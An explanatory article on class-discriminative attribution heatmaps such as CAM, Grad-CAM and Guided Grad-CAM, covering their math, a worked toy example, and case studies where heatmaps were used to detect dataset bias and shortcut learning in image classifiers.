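# Class-discriminative heatmaps as a test for dataset bias and untrustworthy image classifiers

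## How does a heatmap show what an image classifier relied on?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "wolf", "husky" or "tiger cat". An attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map, is a picture that shows how important each part of the photograph was to the classifier's output. Researchers usually lay it over the photograph, with the important parts in warm colours. Some attribution maps are class-discriminative, meaning that they change with the class. For example, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each highlight the matching animal. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the best-known method for making such maps in *Grad-CAM*, and proposed using it to find bias in training data and to help people judge whether a classifier deserves their trust.

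### Why accuracy is not enough

Engineers need such a tool because of how they test classifiers. They train a classifier on part of a collection of labelled photographs and measure its accuracy on the rest. Suppose nearly every wolf in the collection stands in snow and nearly every husky stands on grass. A classifier that detects snow and ignores the animal will do well on the training images and just as well on the held-out images, because the wolves there stand in snow too. A classifier that recognizes the shape of the muzzle might get the same score, so the score doesn't show which feature a classifier uses. The difference appears only when the classifiers are tested on photographs that break the pattern, such as one of a husky in snow.

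Snow is a spurious feature here because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The lopsided collection is an example of dataset bias, a regularity in the collected data that does not hold where people will use the classifier. A classifier trained on biased data may or may not depend on that regularity. A spurious model is one that a test has shown to depend on a given spurious feature, and a normal model is one that the same test has shown not to depend on it.

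A heatmap can lead an engineer to suspect that a classifier relies on snow to tell wolves from huskies, even if nobody had thought of snow beforehand. The engineer computes the heatmap for ordinary images and sees that the snow is highlighted. A test set with huskies in snow and wolves on grass could also check for this, but whoever builds it must already suspect the snow, and a photograph contains many other things that could be suspected.

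Whether that works depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. The first concerns trust, which here means a person's willingness to rely on the classifier's output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) argued that explaining individual predictions is important for assessing trust. Users need calibrated trust, which is high when the classifier is reliable and low when it is not. A method that made every classifier look sensible would raise trust but make it poorly calibrated.

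The other property, faithfulness, is the degree to which the map reflects what the classifier computed rather than what looks sensible to a person. Selvaraju and colleagues expected a trade-off between faithfulness and readability, since a perfectly faithful explanation of a deep network would be a complete description of the network, which nobody could read. When looking for dataset bias, the worst failure is a readable but unfaithful map, such as one that outlines the wolf when the network used the snow.

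### From feature maps to CAM

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches it. The resulting grid of match strengths is a feature map. The network then usually applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each later layer slides its own filters across the feature maps of the layer before it. Early filters match edges and patches of colour, while later ones match increasingly complex combinations of these, so a late feature map may have high values wherever there is fur, or a wheel, or snow.

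The grids shrink along the way. In VGG-16, which many of these experiments use, a feature map in the last convolutional layer has only 14 × 14 cells, but each cell still corresponds to a place in the photograph. Many networks then use fully connected layers, which mix the cells and lose their spatial arrangement. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore consider the last convolutional layer the best one to examine, because its features are the most meaningful ones that still have a location.

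The earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), applies to a special case in which one line of algebra gives the locations. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used networks in which the last convolutional layer is followed by global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with the average of its cells. A single linear layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of those averages.

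Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. The score for class $c$ is

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right)$$

These are finite sums, so their order makes no difference, and one can do the sum over feature maps first:

$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \right)$$

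The expression in the second pair of brackets has one value for each cell, and this grid of values is the class activation map. The class score is exactly the average of these values, so the map omits nothing from this last part of the network's calculation. (The equations omit a constant bias term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it hardly affected accuracy.) To display the map, one enlarges it to the size of the photograph and overlays it.

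The feature maps are the same for every class, so the heatmap is class-discriminative only because the weights $w^c_k$ differ. Zhou and colleagues show heatmaps for the five top-scoring classes on one photograph of a domed building. The heatmap for "dome" highlights the rounded upper part, and the one for "palace" highlights the flat part below.

To use CAM on a network with fully connected layers, someone has to replace those layers with global average pooling and one linear layer, then retrain the network. Zhou and colleagues report that this change raised error on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%. For anyone auditing a classifier, perhaps the larger problem is that the map explains the retrained network rather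 than the one that was deployed.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM also uses a weighted sum of feature maps, but it calculates the weights from gradients instead of taking them from the final layer, so it works without changing the network. Each gradient is the rate at which the class score would change if one cell of one feature map increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these gradients in one pass from the score back to the chosen layer.

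The calculation starts from the class score before the softmax, the final step that turns raw scores into probabilities adding up to one. Softmax ties the classes together, since the probability of "wolf" rises whenever the score for "husky" falls, and the raw score avoids that entanglement. For each feature map, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all cells to get a single weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

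It then forms the weighted sum of the feature maps and applies a ReLU to it:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k \right)$$

The grid $L^c$ is the heatmap, and smooth interpolation enlarges it to the size of the photograph. The ReLU keeps only the cells that push the class score up. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that cells with negative values probably belong to other classes. To test the ReLU's effect, they drew a box around the hottest region and compared it with the object's true position. Without the ReLU, the error rate on this test rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. The maps also got steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers of the network.

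For the networks that CAM can handle, the two methods agree. There the score is a weighted sum of averages, so raising any one cell of feature map $k$ by a small amount raises the score by $w^c_k / Z$ times that amount. The gradient is the same in every cell, and averaging it changes nothing:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

Grad-CAM's weights are thus CAM's weights divided by the number of cells. Software rescales a map before displaying it, which removes this constant factor, so the two methods' pictures differ only because Grad-CAM applies a ReLU.

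When there are more layers between the feature maps and the score, the cells of the map need not add up to the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a partial linearization of the rest of the network, which means that it approximates a curved function with a linear one near the given image. The gradient may also differ from cell to cell, and averaging it can then put heat in the wrong place. In return, the method works on any convolutional network whose output has a gradient, including systems that write captions or answer questions about pictures. It needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image.

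### A worked example

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a toy network whose last convolutional layer produces two 2 × 2 feature maps, followed by global average pooling and a linear layer. The input photograph shows a husky at the top left and snow along the bottom. Feature map 1 responds to the animal and feature map 2 to the snow. The linear layer's weights for maps 1 and 2 are 0.1 and 0.5 for "wolf", and 0.6 and −0.4 for "husky", as one might expect after training on wolves in snow and huskies on grass.

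| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 (animal) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 (snow) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| "Wolf": 0.1 × map 1 + 0.5 × map 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| "Husky": 0.6 × map 1 − 0.4 × map 2 | 2.4 | 0 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| "Husky" after the ReLU | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map for "wolf" is brightest on the snow, and the map for "husky" shows only the animal. Averaging the cells (before the ReLU) gives class scores of 1.1 for "wolf" and −0.2 for "husky", which the softmax turns into about 79% and 21%. The classifier gets the picture wrong, and the "wolf" map points to the snow as the reason, since it contributes ten elevenths of the winning score. Setting feature map 2 to zero changes the scores to 0.1 and 0.6, and the answer to "husky". Calculating the weights from gradients makes each one a quarter as large, so the "wolf" map becomes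 0.1, 0, 0.25 and 0.75 but keeps the same pattern.

The table also shows several ways to misread a map. The snow looks irrelevant in the "husky" map because the ReLU removes evidence against the class, but the snow lowered the husky score a lot. To show such evidence, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging them, and they call the results counterfactual explanations. In the toy case, this gives "husky" a map with heat only on the snow.

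Brightness can also mislead, because software rescales each map to its own maximum. The 2.4 in the "husky" map and the 3 in the "wolf" map therefore look equally hot, and even a class with almost no probability can get a vivid map. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, too slightly for anyone to see, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They reasonably took this as a sign that the method is robust to such tampering, but it also means that a well-placed hot spot doesn't show how much the class mattered to the final answer.

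A class-discriminative map marks what raised the score of one class, which can differ from what made that class win. If the toy network gave snow a weight of 0.5 for "husky" as well as for "wolf", snow would add the same amount to both scores. Since the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, snow would have no influence on which class wins, yet it would be the hottest region in both maps. Anyone who finds snow highlighted in the "wolf" map should therefore check the "husky" map too before concluding that snow decided the classification.

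### Guided Grad-CAM

A heatmap of 14 × 14 cells can highlight the cat, but it cannot show whether the classifier relied on the stripes or the ears. It can also miss small or thin things. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, one failed case missed bicycles, and they suggested that the maps' low resolution was the cause. A heatmap could plausibly also miss a spurious feature as small as a watermark.

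They therefore combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, an older method that works at pixel resolution. Like ordinary backpropagation, it sends a signal from the class score back to the image. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the two methods differ in how they treat the signal at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the unit was inactive on the forward pass. The deconvolution method, DeconvNet, blocks it wherever the returning signal is negative. Guided backpropagation blocks it in both cases. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced the guided rule, showed that it gives cleaner pictures than DeconvNet, with crisp fur, whiskers and outlines.

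Those pictures hardly change with the class, however. In the photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produces images for "tiger cat" and "boxer" that a viewer cannot tell apart, and both show both animals. Part of the reason is that classes differ largely in the sign of each feature's effect. A feature that raises the score for "cat" may lower the score for "dog". Guided backpropagation loses much of this information because it discards every negative signal at every layer. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the same rule in Grad-CAM's gradient calculation, the maps also separated the classes less well.

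*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet essentially recover the input image in part, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decision. The pictures look convincing because they roughly reproduce the photograph.

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, after enlarging the Grad-CAM map to full size. Where Grad-CAM is zero, the product is zero, so the map for "tiger cat" omits the dog and keeps fine detail only on the cat. The cat's stripes are sharp, and Selvaraju and colleagues interpret them as the network's evidence for that particular kind of cat. If the 2018 analysis is right, the stripes in the map are only weak evidence that the network used them, because Grad-CAM selects the region based on the class, but the detail inside it comes from a method that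 would have drawn any strong edges there.

### Three other methods

Later experiments compare Grad-CAM with methods that rest on different principles.

LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and blanks out random selections of them. It then fits a linear formula to the classifier's scores on the altered copies and uses each patch's coefficient as its importance. *GLIME* (2023) gives the full procedure. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that this formula can differ greatly from the network it approximates, and that every new image requires a new fit.

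SmoothGrad adds random noise to each of many copies of the photograph, computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels for every copy, and averages the gradients. Averaging removes much of the speckle that makes a single gradient map hard to read.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. At each layer, it divides each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, according to how much each contributed. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, groups it with guided backpropagation because both replace the usual backward-pass rule with their own.

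### Can people tell which class a map is for?

A Grad-CAM map is mathematically guaranteed to be able to change with the class, but a person looking at the map may not be able to tell which class it shows. Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell, using 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They chose photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection, that contained objects from exactly two categories. They then visualized one category at a time, using AlexNet and VGG-16 as the classifiers, and asked workers which of the two categories each visualization depicted. Applying four visualization methods to 90 image-category pairs produced 360 visualizations, each of which received nine ratings.

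| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Deconvolution | 53.33% |
| Deconvolution with Grad-CAM | 60.37% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

(The early preprint prints 61.23% for deconvolution with Grad-CAM as well, although it also states that Guided Grad-CAM did best of all the methods. The revised text has 60.37%, which removes the conflict.)

In a shorter paper on the same method, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) specify that the workers chose between the two categories present in the photograph, so random guessing would be right half the time. Guided backpropagation did no better than chance, which fits the theory that it mostly redraws the image. Guided Grad-CAM scored about 11 percentage points above chance and 16.79 points above guided backpropagation. That is a real improvement, but people using it still named the wrong category nearly four times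 in ten on an easy question.

Each method received 810 ratings, but these cover only 90 pairs, and nine people looking at the same confusing picture will tend to make the same mistake. If we count pairs instead of ratings, the margin of error on the 61% is roughly ten points either way, so Guided Grad-CAM is only just distinguishable from chance. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because every method was tested on the same 90 pairs.

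This test can penalize the heatmaps that would reveal bias. It counts an answer as correct when the worker names the category that the researchers visualized, which is easiest when the heatmap highlights the object itself. Suppose a network recognizes sheep by the grass around them, and it is given a photograph of a sheep and a dog in a meadow. A faithful map for "sheep" would highlight the grass, so workers would be unsure which category it showed, and the method would score lower even though the map was accurate. Tests that score a map by how well it locates the object have the same weakness. Both kinds of test measure how well heatmaps work on networks that rely on the object, but not on networks that rely on something else, which matter most for finding bias.

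Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness without human judgement. They covered one patch of an image at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting ranking of patches with the ranking by heat. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Averaged over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.261, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation and 0.208 for CAM. Covering patches is an imperfect test, because a photograph with a square missing is unlike anything in the training data and the result depends on the size of the square. Even allowing for that, 0.25 is low. Grad-CAM was better than the earlier methods at marking the regions that changed the score, but its ranking of patches still agreed only loosely with the ranking by score change.

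## How have heatmaps been used to find dataset bias?

In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues demonstrated how heatmaps can help find dataset bias. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, saw from its heatmaps that it seemed to rely on gender, and changed the training data. Other researchers have used heatmaps in similar ways on image captions, chest X-rays and photographs of horses, but the amount of other evidence supporting their findings varies widely.

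### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues took the 250 most relevant photographs for each of the two classes from a popular image search engine. They then fine-tuned VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, on these photographs. The classifier had good accuracy on validation images from the same search engine, but its accuracy fell to 82% at test time.

Grad-CAM maps of the doctor-nurse classifier's predictions highlighted people's faces and hairstyles. In one example, the classifier correctly answered "nurse", and the map highlighted the person's face. In two others, it mistook a doctor for a nurse, and the maps highlighted the face and hair. It mistook several female doctors for nurses and several male nurses for doctors. These errors matched the gender imbalance in the search results, where 78% of the doctor photographs showed men and 93% of the nurse photographs showed women.

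Selvaraju and colleagues added images of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the classifier. It now scored 90% on what they call a more balanced test set. The new maps highlighted short sleeves on the nurse, and a white coat and stethoscope on the doctors.

Nobody tried to find the bias without the maps, so we can't tell how much the maps contributed. The training set had only 500 photographs, so a quick count would have shown the imbalance. By the percentages above, about 55 of the doctors were women and 17 or 18 of the nurses were men. Looking through the misclassified photographs would have suggested the same bias. Doctor versus nurse is also the pair someone would choose if they were already thinking about gender.

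Heat on the face could also mean that the classifier relies on a nurse's cap, a surgical mask or a pair of glasses rather than gender, and a map of 14 × 14 cells can't separate them. Gender is the best guess because of the pattern of mistakes, which can be seen without a heatmap.

It is unclear whether the 82% and 90% scores come from the same test set, which matters because a biased classifier's score depends on the gender balance of the photographs. A classifier that answered "doctor" for every man and "nurse" for every woman would get 78% of the doctors and 93% of the nurses right on photographs with the same gender proportions as the search engine's results, an average of 85.5%. On a set with equal numbers of men and women in each class, it would score 50%.

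If the 82% was measured on images with the search engine's proportions, the first classifier might have used almost nothing but gender. Its score on balanced images could then have been far lower, which would make the improvement much larger than eight points. If the 82% was measured on a balanced set, gender alone can have decided the label for at most 36% of the photographs, and that figure assumes the classifier got all the others right. The improvement would then be eight points, and the original problem would be milder than the maps suggest.

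Selvaraju and colleagues write that the retrained classifier uses the right regions. But nurses carry stethoscopes too, and short sleeves may reflect how stock photographs are staged as much as the gender imbalance did. The maps show that the classifier moved from a cue people find objectionable to one they find reasonable. They don't show whether the new cue works outside search-engine photographs.

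### Gender in image captions

Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied a similar bias in *Women also Snowboard*, but scored the heatmaps over a whole test set instead of showing a few examples. Their system captions photographs one word at a time, using a convolutional network for the picture and a language network for the words. They trained it on photographs from MSCOCO, a large human-captioned collection in which men outnumbered women by about three to one.

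The captioner made errors mostly in one direction. It used a word of the wrong gender for 34% of the women and only 4% of the men. When the test set contained 500 photographs of each, its overall error rate rose from 12.8% to 19.3%. (Neutral words such as "person" did not count as errors.)

Burns and colleagues used two kinds of map to see which part of the picture led to the word "man" or "woman". The first was Grad-CAM, applied to that single word instead of the whole caption. The second was an occlusion map, made by covering patches as in the faithfulness test of Grad-CAM, but with a 10 × 10 grid and the probability of the word as the score. Because MSCOCO includes the outline of each person, they could check whether the hottest point of a map lay on a person.

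For the occlusion maps, the cell that mattered most did so 42.8% of the time, compared with 21.3% for a point chosen at random. When it fell elsewhere, it was more often on umbrellas, benches and suitcases for women, and on trucks, couches and pizzas for men.

The occlusion test probably understates how much the captioner used the person, so these numbers don't mean that context decided more than half the words. Each cell covers only a small part of the picture. If it hides a woman's face, her hair and clothes may still be visible, and the probability of "woman" may hardly change. The captioner also chooses each word partly from the words before it, and a heatmap over the photograph can't show that influence.

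The captions also provide evidence of bias that doesn't depend on heatmaps. Among captions that mention a person and a motorcycle, 40% of those written by humans use a male word, compared with 81% of those generated by the captioner. The captioner had learned an association from the data and exaggerated it.

Burns and colleagues also tried the remedy from the doctor and nurse case, resampling the training photographs so that women appeared as often as men. The error rate barely changed, going from 12.83% to 12.85% on the original test set and from 19.3% to 18.3% on the balanced one. They suggest that equal totals may not be enough if women and men are still unequally represented in, say, photographs with umbrellas.

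A training method called Equalizer worked better. It covers the person in some training photographs and penalizes the captioner for favouring either gender in them, while rewarding confident answers when the person is visible. Errors fell to 7.0% and 8.1%, and the hottest points on the heatmaps lay on people more often. A fix based on a heatmap and a head count can therefore do very little, even when both show the same problem.

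### Pneumonia and the hospital

In medical images, the spurious feature is often a sign of where the image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems (Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University). The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Mount Sinai's rate was higher partly because its patients were sicker and partly because its labelling program counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

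They measured performance with the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A classifier trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Much of the joint classifier's apparent skill, an AUC of 0.931, must have come from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. When tested on each hospital system separately, the joint classifier scored only 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as classifiers trained on one system.

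Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from their pneumonia classifier, to identify the hospital system each image came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. They then made CAM-style heatmaps for this network, which show that the images contain traces of their origin and where those traces are. Because the heatmaps explain only the hospital network's predictions, they don't show whether the pneumonia classifier used the traces.

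A CAM has one value per cell for each class, so one can turn every cell into a small classifier of its own. With $Y_{ij}$ for the value at row $i$ and column $j$, the probability that a cell assigns to NIH is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{Y^{\text{NIH}}_{ij}}}{e^{Y^{\text{NIH}}_{ij}} + e^{Y^{\text{Mount Sinai}}_{ij}} + e^{Y^{\text{Indiana}}_{ij}}}$$

In 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital correctly with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the hospital were therefore spread across most of the image, and may have come from image processing or file compression.

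In the maps of single images, by contrast, the heat falls on a metal token in the corner that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. To make these maps, Zech and colleagues subtracted the other hospitals' scores from the NIH score in each cell and then subtracted the average over all cells, which removes any evidence spread evenly across the image. They explain this, and the token was influential. But a reader who saw only these maps might crop out the token and think the problem solved, when most of the remaining image would still identify the hospital.

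The best evidence about the pneumonia classifier came from an experiment that did not use heatmaps. Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, each half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and trained a classifier on each set. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, but the split of cases between the two hospital systems varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
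|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the classifier did on images from the hospitals it was trained on. On images from Indiana, which were not part of its training data, it did worse than the classifier trained on balanced data, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. These results are good evidence that the classifiers exploited the hospital of origin, and that evidence does not depend on heatmaps.

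### COVID-19 and features without a location

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. They conclude that the classifiers relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease and failed in new hospitals. According to a summary in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, they used explanation methods together with generative adversarial networks. These networks produce realistic artificial images, so they offer evidence separate from heatmaps.

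DeGrave and colleagues also argue that testing a classifier on outside data does not ensure that it relies on medically relevant signs. In an example from Zech and colleagues, a classifier could learn to detect the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung instead of the collapse itself. It might pass an outside test, because other hospitals also use chest tubes, but still miss untreated patients in an emergency department. A heatmap could reveal this problem when an accuracy score from another hospital would not, because heat on the tube would immediately look suspicious.

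Other regularities in the same kind of data are not confined to one part of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, image sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative cases. Three collections curated by medical professionals showed neither difference. The method uses networks that are each trained to detect one particular shortcut. If such a "detective" can separate the positive images from the negative ones better than chance, the collection contains that shortcut.

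Sharpness is a property of the whole image. A classifier that used it might produce a heatmap that highlights the ribs or the edge of the heart, where sharpness is easiest to measure, and a radiologist could easily mistake this for evidence that the classifier relies on anatomy.

### The horse and the source tag

The clearest case of a heatmap leading researchers to a dataset bias comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for systems that solve a task with an unintended cue. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language, but according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing a face.

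Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, which also supplied the images for the Grad-CAM human study. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes the statistics of many small image patches as a list of numbers. Both were very accurate on horses. Grad-CAM requires convolutional layers, which the older classifier lacks, so the researchers made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation.

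For one photograph of a horse, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner, text crediting the picture's origin. Lapuschkin and colleagues went through the collection and found that such tags appeared distinctively on horse images, in about a fifth of them. The researchers write that this had gone unnoticed in the collection, which has 9,963 images. The test images had the tags too, so the accuracy score did not reveal the problem.

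Cutting the tag out of horse photographs made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident but hardly changed the deep network's output. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". By this test, the Fisher vector classifier is a spurious model with respect to the tag, and the deep network is a normal one.

This is a much stronger case than the one with the doctors and nurses. Few people would have thought to count source tags if the map had not drawn attention to the corner, and the test with edited photographs could have shown that the guess was wrong.

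### Clustering the maps

Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, a person who checks ten maps will probably see one, but a rarer cue could go unnoticed for a long time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts many maps into groups so that a person only has to look at the groups.

SpRAy first computes a relevance map for every image of a class. It then applies spectral clustering, which in its standard form starts by measuring how similar each pair of maps is. Write $W_{ij}$ for the similarity of maps $i$ and $j$, and $D$ for the diagonal matrix that holds each map's total similarity to all the others. The method computes the eigenvalues of

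$$L = D - W$$

The reason that this reveals groups is an identity. If we give every map $i$ a number $f_i$, then

$$f^\top L f = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} (f_i - f_j)^2$$

The right-hand side is small when similar maps have similar numbers. If the maps fall into two groups that have little in common, we can give one group +1 and the other −1 and keep the right-hand side small, which produces a small eigenvalue. In general, the number of eigenvalues near zero equals the number of groups, and a large gap separates these eigenvalues from the next one.

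Suppose two maps are hot in the lower left corner and two are hot on the horse, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.4 is positive on one pair and negative on the other, so its signs identify each map's group.

For the Fisher vector classifier and the class "horse", SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps. In one, the heat was on a horse and rider, and in another it was on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The source tag accounted for the other two groups, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. This split suggests that SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the heat is, not by what is there. The method therefore suits a tag that is always in a corner, but snow might not form a group if it lies at the bottom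 of some photographs and fills the background of others.

SpRAy also revealed a pattern that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected the deep network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. In one group of the "aeroplane" heatmaps, the heat lay along the borders of the image. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the others at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. When the researchers changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

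So the network that had passed the test for source tags failed one for padding. The aeroplane case is also a rare example of a missed bias. Published cases are mostly successes, so we can't tell from them how often someone checks a set of heatmaps, sees nothing odd, and keeps a model that relies on spurious features.

Clustering saves people from looking at hundreds of near-identical heatmaps, but they still have to work out what each group has in common. For example, they have to recognize that the corner contains a tag, or that a blue border comes from software and not from the sky.

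### Heatmaps as a routine check

Applied papers often use heatmaps to reassure readers about a classifier rather than to look for bias. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* describes a classifier with 90% accuracy, close to a radiologist's 91.8%. It shows Grad-CAM maps for one slice with ordinary pneumonia and two with COVID-19, and concludes in the captions that the model is "paying attention to relevant locations of the image". Three slices are very little evidence, and heat in the right part of the lung doesn't rule out that the model is using a feature like contrast, which is also present there.

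Heatmaps can also look sensible when the dataset is biased. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* summarizes work by Bassi and Attux, who isolated the lungs in X-rays before classifying them. Their relevance maps highlighted areas that radiologists consider potentially important for COVID-19, but their experiments indicated that the database was biased.

*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) compares five classifiers that label lung CT slices as normal, benign or malignant. The dataset has 1,190 slices from 110 patients, and the classifiers' accuracies range from 83% to 89%. Grad-CAM maps for ten test slices differ greatly between classifiers. DenseNet161 has the second-highest accuracy, at 88%, but its maps often highlight the edges of the image instead of the lungs. Panboonyuen interprets this as a sign of shortcut learning, in which a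 classifier relies on edges or background artefacts.

That may well be right, but the paper doesn't test it. Cropping or blanking the edges and classifying the slices again would have checked it directly. Panboonyuen defines a suitable score, the drop in the classifier's confidence after masking the hot region, but reports no values for it. Without them, we can't tell whether DenseNet161 used the edges or the heatmap misrepresented what it used.

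The paper's remarks on the vision transformer show how loose this kind of reading can be. This network compares patches of the image with one another instead of sliding filters across it. According to the abstract, Grad-CAM is markedly less faithful for the transformer, but according to the results section, the transformer's maps are the most precise at locating tumours. Both could be true, since a map can highlight the tumour without reflecting what the network computed, but showing this would require the missing scores.

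### From a hot region to a prediction

The horse and doctor cases involve the same reasoning. Someone sees that the heatmap highlights an unexpected region and guesses which feature there is responsible. They check the data to see whether that feature correlates with the label. Then they predict how the classifier will treat images that have the feature but not the label, or the reverse.

Researchers' guesses about which feature a classifier uses are the least secure part of the process, because a heatmap shows only where in the image the classifier found evidence. In one study, researchers interpreted heat on a face as gender, and in another they interpreted heat at the edge of a CT slice as an artefact. People tend to guess features they already know about.

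Inspecting the data can refute a guess. If half the doctors in the search results had been women, the gender explanation would have been doubtful. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* recommends analyzing the data thoroughly before training a model, to catch predictors such as text annotations and the patient's position. But the data alone can't show whether a classifier relies on such a predictor. The two horse classifiers learned from the same tagged photographs, and only one of them relied on the tag.

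The prediction about new images separates those two classifiers, and it works best when it is specific. The prediction that a classifier will label a Ferrari a horse if a tag is added could hardly come true unless the classifier relied on the tag. The prediction that a classifier will do worse in Indiana would come true if it relied on any feature that differs between hospitals, so it supports the general suspicion that the classifier uses the hospital of origin, but not the specific one that it uses the metal token. Selvaraju and colleagues could have predicted that their first classifier would do much worse on female doctors than on male ones. They mention several such errors but give no error rates by gender, which would have tested the idea more directly than the rise from 82% to 90%.

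## How is a suspicion raised by a heatmap confirmed?

When a heatmap for "cow" highlights the grass, the classifier could be responding to a shade of green, a fine texture, a fence or the outline of the cow's legs. The engineer has to guess which one and test whether the classifier's answer depends on it.

Even if a guess about which feature the classifier relies on is correct, the heatmap can't show whether relying on it is a fault, because that depends on where people will use the classifier. Cows stand on grass more often than camels do, and a person looking at a blurred brown shape would use the field to decide what it was. The grass is reasonable evidence if people will only use the classifier on dairy farms, but it will cause mistakes if they will also use it on beaches.

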